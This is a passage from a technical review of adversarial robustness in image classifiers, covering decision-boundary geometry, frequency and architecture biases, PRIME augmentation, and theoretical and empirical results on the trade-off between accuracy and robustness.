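Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale tested. One series of experiments increased the network's size, the amount of data and the length of training together. Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, with about 77 times as much computation.

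## How training data and architecture shape the distance to the boundary

A network's decision boundary tends to lie close to an image in the directions the network uses to tell classes apart, and much farther away in others. From 2020 on, members of the Lausanne group used this pattern to find out what a network has learned. They changed the training images or the architecture and measured how the distance to the boundary changed in each direction.

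### Measuring the distance within a subspace

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, restricted the search for a minimal perturbation to a chosen subspace S of the input space:

Δ_S(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to r ∈ S and k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

This is the same kind of search as for semi-random noise, except that the researchers choose the subspace instead of drawing it at random.

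For deep networks, they used a version of DeepFool that searches only within S. They chose it for its speed and wrote that slower attacks generally find very similar perturbations. But later tests found much shorter perturbations on larger networks, so the differences in distance between subspaces are more trustworthy than the distances.

The first test of the method used artificial data for which the direction separating the classes was known in advance. The training set had 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. One direction, u, separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers reached 100% test accuracy. The table gives median distances to the boundary for this network and for a linear classifier.

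| Directions searched | Deep network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| u only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions in the whole space | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The boundary was closest along u, as expected. The paper's formula for the data implies a distance of 5 along u, so the two classes were probably half as far apart as the formula specifies. But the distance in the noise directions was finite, even for the linear classifier.

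The reason is that the training set is finite. Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds up all the points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If the classes lie at +ε and −ε along u, the N contributions along u add up to Nε. In each noise direction, the contributions mostly cancel out and leave about σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The boundary is then farther away in a set of S noise directions than along u by a factor of about

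ε√N / (σ√S)

With ε = 2.5, N = 10,000, σ = 1 and S = 99, this factor is 25. The fully trained linear classifier in the table had a factor of 15.

The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions always contain a little of u, so the boundary is about equally far away whichever three are drawn. By the √(d/m) rule, the linear classifier's distance should be about √(100/3) × 2.5 = 14, close to the measured 12.1.

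### Which frequencies a network uses

Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful for real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like soft shading, while high-frequency patterns alternate every pixel or two, like fine stripes. The discrete cosine transform represents any image as a weighted sum of such patterns. The researchers measured the distance to the boundary in small blocks of neighbouring frequencies, from the lowest to the highest.

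On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network uses features of all frequencies, including patterns too fine for people to notice.

To find out whether the data or the network caused this profile, researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The swapped images look like noise to a person but contain the same information. On MNIST and ImageNet, the profile flipped too, though not as an exact mirror image, and the boundary was now close at high frequencies. This shows that the profile is not just a property of the architecture.

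Another experiment removed features from the training data by deleting all but the lowest quarter of the frequency components from the CIFAR-10 images. When networks were trained on these "low-pass" images, the decision boundary moved far from the images in high-frequency directions. The table shows test accuracy for each combination of training and test images.

| Network | Trained on ordinary images, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on ordinary |
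|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% |

Training on low-pass images, which lack fine detail, lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 3 to 5 percentage points. A network trained this way has no nearby boundary in the high-frequency directions, so adding fine detail rarely changes its classification. A network trained on ordinary pictures does have a nearby boundary in those directions, and removing fine detail pushes many pictures across it.

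The boundary reflects the features a network uses, so a large distance to it in some direction is not evidence that the data lack useful features there. For example, a network trained on ordinary MNIST has a distant boundary at high frequencies. But when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST, a ResNet-18 still reached 98.7% accuracy using the rest.

Networks also lose boundaries when further training no longer requires them. In another experiment, a DenseNet-121 trained on both low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images reached 86.6% accuracy on the low-pass images and 57.3% on the high-pass ones. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone, its accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing, and the boundary moved farther from the images at high frequencies. Another 30 epochs on both kinds restored most of the boundary and raised accuracy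 on high-pass images to 59.1%.

### Small changes to the training images

Moving the training points slightly can change the boundary completely. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed this with artificial data that a network could classify in two ways. The two classes lay at +ε and −ε along one direction, u₁, and alternated every 10 units along another, u₂. When ε was below 0.2, the network almost ignored u₁ and learned the alternating pattern. When ε was above 0.5, it suddenly switched to a straight boundary across u₁. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the two boundaries.

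The researchers suspect that training favours boundaries that allow straight paths between points of the same class, which is consistent with their earlier work on connected regions. They acknowledge that other biases could produce the same switch.

They see a similar effect in adversarial training. It moved the boundary farther away at all frequencies, especially high ones, although the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network were almost entirely low-frequency. In the ordinary ImageNet network, the boundary in high-frequency directions was already too far away for any of the training perturbations to reach, yet adversarial training still moved it most in those directions. They conclude that small shifts in some directions can make a network ignore features in others. The artificial example makes this plausible, but it doesn't show which features the image networks stopped using.

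Modifying a few training images is enough to change the boundary near them. In one experiment, researchers replaced 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool and fine-tuned a ResNet-18. Its test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images. Robustness on training images that an attack has already perturbed may therefore be weak evidence of robustness elsewhere.

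The flipped images also show a limit to how well networks adapt to their data. The next table compares adversarial training on the original and flipped versions of CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The attacker could make the same changes to the underlying picture in both cases.

| Network | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 50.2% | 35.6% |
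| ResNet-18 | 52.4% | 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 54.9% | 42.3% |

Flipping the images lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points under ordinary training, but it lowered robust accuracy by 13 to 15 points under adversarial training. The researchers did not tune the training for flipped images, which may explain part of the loss. Still, both versions contain the same information, so the architectures seem to suit one arrangement of it better than the other.

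### Directions that an architecture prefers

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, measured such preferences with a task that should be easy. Each example is a 32 × 32 greyscale image

x = εyv + noise

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and v is a fixed pattern of length 1. The noise is at right angles to v, so a linear classifier that looks only at v makes no mistakes. With ε = 1 and a noise level of σ = 3, however, the noise is about 96 times as long as the useful part. The researchers repeated the task with a different frequency pattern as v each time, always with 10,000 training images.

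Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, solved every version. LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 solved only some, and which ones they solved varied by network. All except LeNet fitted nearly 100% of the training images even when they failed on new ones, so they had memorised noise instead of finding v.

Pooling is a major cause. A pooling layer shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values, for instance by averaging each pair. Fine stripes can then look the same as broad ones, so two frequencies merge into one. Suppose averaging keeps 98% of a low-frequency pattern and 20% of the high-frequency pattern that merges with it. By the paper's formula, with ε = σ and the image halved in size, the best possible accuracy is almost 100% if the useful signal is at the low frequency, because the noise merged with it is weak, but about 58% if the signal is at the high frequency,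 where that noise is strong.

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well at all frequencies. Pooling can also slow learning in some directions without destroying information, because the noise it lets through makes training unstable.

Testing every direction by training a new network would take far too long. They found a shortcut that needs no training or data:

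1. Give the network random starting weights and compute the gradient of its output with respect to the input.
2. Repeat this with many other sets of random weights.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on.

They call the resulting list the network's neural anisotropy directions. An untrained network's output is most sensitive to changes along the first directions, which should make features along them easier to learn. As expected, test accuracy on the artificial task fell steadily from the first directions to the last. The drop was sharpest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the two networks that do best on real photographs. With enough training data, ResNet-18 learned the task in any direction, so the architecture's bias makes some features harder to learn but not impossible.

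Fully connected networks have no such preference. The researchers proved this for networks with one hidden layer and found that a network with three solved every version of the task.

### What the preferences predict on CIFAR-10

To test whether these directions matter for real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a spurious class code to the CIFAR-10 training images. They replaced each image's content along two neighbouring directions from the list with values of +0.05 or −0.05. With three colour channels, this gives six signs, or 64 combinations, enough to encode the ten classes. A network that relied on the code alone could learn the training labels perfectly but would fail on test images without it.

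A ResNet-18 failed on ordinary test images when the code was in the first directions. When the code was in the last ones, it had little effect, and the network classified those images almost as well as usual. Another experiment reversed the order of the images' components along the whole list of directions, which preserves all the information. Networks trained on the reversed images still fitted the training set but did much worse on the test set. Both results support the idea that convolutional networks work well on photographs partly because their preferred directions match the useful features.

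A network's preference for some directions over others directly affects the distance to the boundary. In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on data with two clues in separate channels, one of size ε = 1 and the other of size ε = 0.5. Either clue was enough to classify the data perfectly. Using the larger clue, or both together, would keep the boundary farther away, but the network often used only the clue that came earlier in its order of preferred directions, even if it was the smaller one. Training therefore doesn't reliably find the most distant boundary that the data allow.

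This preference can even keep a network from learning the simpler boundary. The same team divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel containing a clue that a linear classifier could use to tell the groups apart. A fully connected network always used the clue. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only when it lay in one of their first directions. Otherwise they learned from the photographs, although this required a more complicated boundary and gave lower test accuracy.

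### PRIME and common corruptions

Networks also fail on common corruptions, which are changes such as fog, blur, sensor noise and heavy compression that nobody chose to fool them. The standard benchmarks apply 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five strengths, and their rules forbid training on those corruptions.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, trained networks on random distortions of three kinds:

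- **Frequency:** a small random filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.
- **Shape:** a smooth random displacement bends the picture slightly.
- **Colour:** a random function maps each colour value to a new one.

For each kind of distortion, PRIME samples from the most random distribution possible within limits on strength and smoothness. It makes three distorted copies of an image, applying up to three distortions in a row to each, and blends them with the original in random proportions.

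The table compares PRIME with two earlier methods. AugMix blends simpler operations such as shifts and shears, and DeepAugment distorts images by running them through altered image-to-image networks. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then on corrupted ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% / 74.0% | 95.2% / 88.6% | – | 94.2% / 89.8% |
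| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% / 51.9% | 78.2% / 64.9% | – | 78.4% / 68.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 88.0% / 49.7% | 88.7% / 60.7% | 86.3% / 67.7% | 85.9% / 71.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% / 39.2% | 77.5% / 48.3% | 76.7% / 52.6% | 77.0% / 55.0% |

PRIME had the highest accuracy on corrupted images in all four comparisons, and training with it took only 1.27 times as long as ordinary training on the 100-class dataset. Combining it with DeepAugment raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images to 59.9%. The gains varied widely between types of corruption, as these ImageNet results show.

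| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 40.6% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| Defocus blur | 38.8% | 47.7% | 51.7% | 47.6% |
| Motion blur | 38.7% | 53.5% | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| Fog | 45.4% | 47.1% | 52.1% | 54.1% |

PRIME more than doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise without adding noise in training. On the 100-class dataset, colour distortions alone raised accuracy under noise from 27% to 67%, while frequency distortions helped most against weather effects. Modas and colleagues attribute much of this to blending, which can produce pictures that look like the test corruptions. For example, blending a picture with a colour-distorted copy can make it look grainy.

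If that explanation is right, PRIME may help less with corruptions that its training images don't resemble. Modas and colleagues also tested it on corruptions chosen to look different from the standard 15. It was still the best of the methods on ImageNet, at 49.6%, but its lead over AugMix shrank from 6.7 to 3.1 percentage points, and its lead over DeepAugment from 2.4 to 1.3.

### Why resistance to corruption and to attacks can differ

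Accuracy in fog depends on the distance to the boundary in the direction that fog moves the image, while robust accuracy depends on the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction. Suppose fog moves a picture by 20 units, the boundary in that direction is 15 units away, and the nearest boundary is 0.2 away. Training on fog-like pictures might move the boundary in the fog direction to 30 and leave the nearest one at 0.2, so the network would classify the foggy picture correctly but be as easy to attack as before. Adversarial training might instead move the nearest boundary from 0.2 to 1 without improving accuracy in fog.

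The two kinds of robustness are most closely linked for Gaussian noise, but the link can fail even for this noise, as it did in the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. PRIME's results do not show whether the nearest boundary moved, because Modas and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks on their networks.

### Vision transformers and pretrained encoders

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used convolutional and fully connected networks. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare them with each other. Pooling explains much of convolutional networks' bias toward certain directions, so transformers may be biased toward different ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left transformers to future work.

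Recent studies of newer models offer related evidence, but they test which frequencies an attack can use, not how far away the boundary is. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial images by frequency and found that four common attacks on three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) on CIFAR-10 worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. This resembles the 2020 profile for ImageNet more than the even profile for CIFAR-10. The difference could come from the architecture or from the method, since an attack doesn't have to use every frequency at which the boundary is close.

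For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks restricted to either low or high frequencies succeed, based on 400 samples and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Success at a fixed limit doesn't show which boundary is closer. If the shortest successful changes were 2/255 at low frequencies and 6/255 at high ones, both attacks would succeed, although the high-frequency boundary would be three times as far away. A direct comparison with the 2020 results would need the shortest perturbation in each band. Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on low-pass images would then test whether its high-frequency boundary also moves away, using less compute than training it again from scratch.

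## Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy on new data

A network can label almost every new photograph correctly and still have its decision boundary very close to each one, because test accuracy depends only on images that occur naturally. Researchers disagree about whether a network could have a distant boundary without losing accuracy. This is possible on some artificial tasks but not on others. On real images, adversarial training with the usual limits on perturbation size lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the method and the amount of data.

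### A perfect classifier with a nearby boundary

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, illustrated the problem with a toy task. Each image had √d × √d pixels and showed either a vertical or a horizontal line, with a value of 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere. They added a faint tint, *a*, to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracted it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A person would classify the images by the direction of the line, but the tint also identifies the class.

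A linear classifier can use the tint by adding up all the pixels, dividing by √d and subtracting 1. With 5 × 5 pixels and a = 0.02, the pixels of a vertical-line image add up to 5.5, so the score is 0.1. For a horizontal line, the sum is 4.5 and the score is −0.1. The classifier labels every image correctly, but each one is only 0.1 from the boundary. Lowering each pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.02 removes the tint and puts the image on the boundary, while the nearest horizontal-line image is about 2.8 away.

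No linear classifier without errors can do better on this task. For two equally common classes, Fawzi and colleagues proved that

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂ + 4MR

where m₁ and m₂ are the average images of the two classes, M is an upper limit on the length of any image, and R is the error rate. In the toy task, the average images are 0.2 apart, so the limit for R = 0 is 0.1. A classifier that makes more errors can be more robust. In the extreme case, one that gives every image the same label has no boundary at all.

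A more flexible classifier can use the direction of the line. For 2 × 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues used a quadratic score equal to (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right). The tint cancels out, so the score is positive for vertical lines and negative for horizontal ones. The images are 0.71 from the boundary whatever the tint, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier when a = 0.05.

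They found a similar pattern when they trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to tell handwritten fours from fives. After they scaled every image to length 1, the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
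| Radial basis function, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 |

Here the more accurate classifiers were also more robust. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable when they are too inflexible for the task. Inflexibility can't be the whole explanation for deep networks, however. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that they are flexible enough to fit random labels perfectly. A flexible network can represent a boundary farther from the data, but ordinary training may not find one.

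### Does high-dimensional geometry make vulnerability unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that almost any classifier must have a nearby boundary when the data have many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but by searching along the inner sphere they found mislabelled points at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

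They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. With 99% accuracy and n = 500, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The average distance is greatest when all the errors lie in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, and nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator.

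The limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network designed for this task, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but the boundary was wrong along more than half of its 500 axes.

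A theorem in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applies even to classifiers that make no errors. It assumes that a smooth generator produces the images from d independent random numbers z, each with a standard normal distribution. "Smooth" here means that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L · t. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images within a distance η of the boundary is at least

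1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and d = 10,000, a typical image has length 100 after scaling, so a perturbation 2% as long as the image would be enough for 83% of images. With d = 100, the perturbation would be 20% as long as the image. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19%, so in both cases the theorem allows much more robustness than that network had. The theorem would also apply to people, so if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

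Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, instead assume that the images of a class are not too concentrated in any part of the input space. If a class spreads evenly over all possible images and the classifier assigns that class to at most half of them, more than 99.9% of its images are either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance 1 of the boundary. Real images are far more concentrated, which weakens the guarantee. If a class of 784-pixel images uses only half of each pixel's brightness range, the guarantee begins only at a distance of about 9.3, a third of the greatest possible distance between two images.

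Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions alone don't make a task harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles both the length of each image vector and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, so their ratio stays the same. CIFAR-10 has about as many dimensions as MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's more complex images.

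Geometry can also make a network vulnerable before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers have adversarial examples, whatever their width. This doesn't show that adversarial examples must remain after training.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

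*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with 95% probability. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. This attack can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of 2.

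Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. Some inputs have a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. Without an attack, such inputs are rare and the true label is usually −1, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Under attack, they are common and the true label is usually +1. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart. For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it loses by relying on the strong feature, it can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

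On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered test images when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full training sets.

Ordinary networks show a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed at 80% accuracy is about a third as large as at 60%. The networks also differ in architecture, so this is weak evidence that accuracy itself is the cause.

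### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that real images also contain patterns like the weak features above. They call a pattern a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and they call a useful feature non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the size limit.

Their main experiment was the same relabelling test that Park and colleagues later applied to universal perturbations. If an ordinary network classified a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, they labelled the image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on such images and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

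| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. When the new class is chosen at random, small traces of robust features in the perturbations might help the new network. When every image of a class gets the same new label, for example when all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible features would call new dogs cats and score badly. The network can only have reached 43.7% by learning from the perturbations.

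Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robust accuracy, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

A mathematical model links non-robust features to the position of the boundary. Suppose two classes have averages at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. A classifier that uses only the first direction is 84% accurate, and its boundary is 1 unit from each class average. The best classifier relies mostly on the second direction because values vary so little there. It is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.12 units from each average. In this model, adversarial training has much the same effect as adding noise in every direction, which makes the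 second direction less useful.

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

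But non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer between networks and that a new network can't learn anything useful from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights.

### Interference between stored features

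A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has values. A layer with n values has only n directions at right angles to each other, so the directions of some features must overlap. The overlap causes little trouble on ordinary images if only a few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can activate many features together.

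Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Activating each of those features by 0.05 raises the "cat" feature by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though each change is small. The effect can grow from layer to layer.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial tasks where they could control the amount of overlap. Superposition was enough to make the networks vulnerable, and projected gradient descent found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps. Networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which offers another explanation for transfer. These experiments show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but they don't measure how much it contributes to the vulnerability of image networks. Stevinson and colleagues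 present superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict in image classification. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and remains so under any perturbation smaller than r. For example, a cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from the dog class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs.

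"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm. It left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
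| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All of these distances are more than twice the attack limit, as the argument requires. Yang and colleagues point out that Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for a task whose classes overlap, so it applies only to data without this separation.

However, separation in a finite sample is weak evidence that the underlying classes are separate, because random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart. In the task above with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels would almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The attack limit is only 0.06, so a dataset from this task would easily pass the same test, yet no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee separation for all possible images, but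 they expect images close to another class to be very rare.

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. The classifier in the proof needs to know every possible cat and dog picture, and a new cat picture may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set there are tasks with these three properties:

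- A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
- A simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy.
- Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over these tasks.

On such tasks, accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle, but they do for anyone who has to learn from that amount of data.

### Why robust training needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a task with two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, with random noise around each. One labelled example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy can require many more.

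For example, let θ have 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses one labelled example as its weights labels more than 99.9% of new examples correctly, but only about a fifth of them if an attacker can change every entry by 0.3. Most of each weight is noise, and its effects largely cancel out on an ordinary example. They add up when an attacker changes every entry in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. Averaging ten examples makes the weights much less noisy and raises the robust accuracy to nearly 100%.

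Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for robust accuracy in their model grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, and proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. MNIST may be easier because most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding them removes small perturbations. The researchers found that adding this rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST.

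The shortage of data also helps to explain why adversarial training overfits so much. Yang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10.

| Training and test condition | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 93.5% | 43.5% |

The adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. This is robust overfitting, which low-curvature activations and early stopping reduce.

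Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% without an attack and from 54.2% to 57.9% under attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy without an attack from 83.5% to 85.2%, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 43%. Overfitting therefore causes part of the loss of accuracy in adversarial training.

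More training data, even if unlabeled, can also improve robustness and reduce the loss of accuracy. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention theoretical cases in which adding data to adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, mainly when the limit ε on perturbation size is very large.

### Does the distance predict the generalisation gap?

If a distant boundary helped a network to generalise, its distance from the training images should predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. For support vector machines, theory links the two. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that deep networks have no such established theory, and that researchers use the word "margin" for three different quantities:

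- The output margin is the difference between class scores.
- The input margin is Δ(x), the distance from the image to the boundary.
- The hidden margin is the distance to the boundary from the image's representation inside the network.

The 2018 study of margin distributions predicted the generalisation gap well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It used the whole distribution of distances to the decision boundary rather than only the smallest, combined measurements from several layers, and adjusted them for scale. This result doesn't establish that the boundary's geometry around the training images determines how well a network generalises, though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. The prediction relied on measurements from hidden layers, and a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

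Mouton and Theunissen (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that input margins, the distances from inputs to the decision boundary, don't generally predict how much accuracy drops from training data to new data. Input margins can predict it if the search for the boundary is limited to suitable directions. These "constrained margins" take into account where the data lie in the input space. On a standard collection of networks for testing such predictors, they generally predicted the drop better than the alternatives, including hidden margins.

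A likely reason is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. Suppose two networks both have a boundary 0.2 away in such a direction, but the nearest boundary in the directions that distinguish one photograph from another is 5 away for one network and 15 for the other. The ordinary input margin is 0.2 for both networks, but a margin constrained to the directions that distinguish photographs would differ.

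A more distant decision boundary does not always mean better generalisation. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, but Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it increased the generalisation gap on unaltered images from 6 to 16 percentage points.

### The measured cost in recent networks

Robust networks still tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, robust ImageNet networks labelled between 50% and 84% of these images correctly, compared with 93.58% for the reference network. Much of that difference could come from newer or larger architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

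How much accuracy is lost depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied networks that recognise where a photograph was taken by finding a matching picture. The score is the percentage of photographs for which the top match is correct. The table gives each training method's best robust score when the ordinary score may fall by no more than a set number of points.

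| Network | Method | Loss of at most 5 points | Loss of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial training | 0 | 21.7 |
| SuperVLAD | New method, ARAFT | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial training | 0 | 28.7 |
| BoQ | New method, ARAFT | 55.3 | 55.3 |

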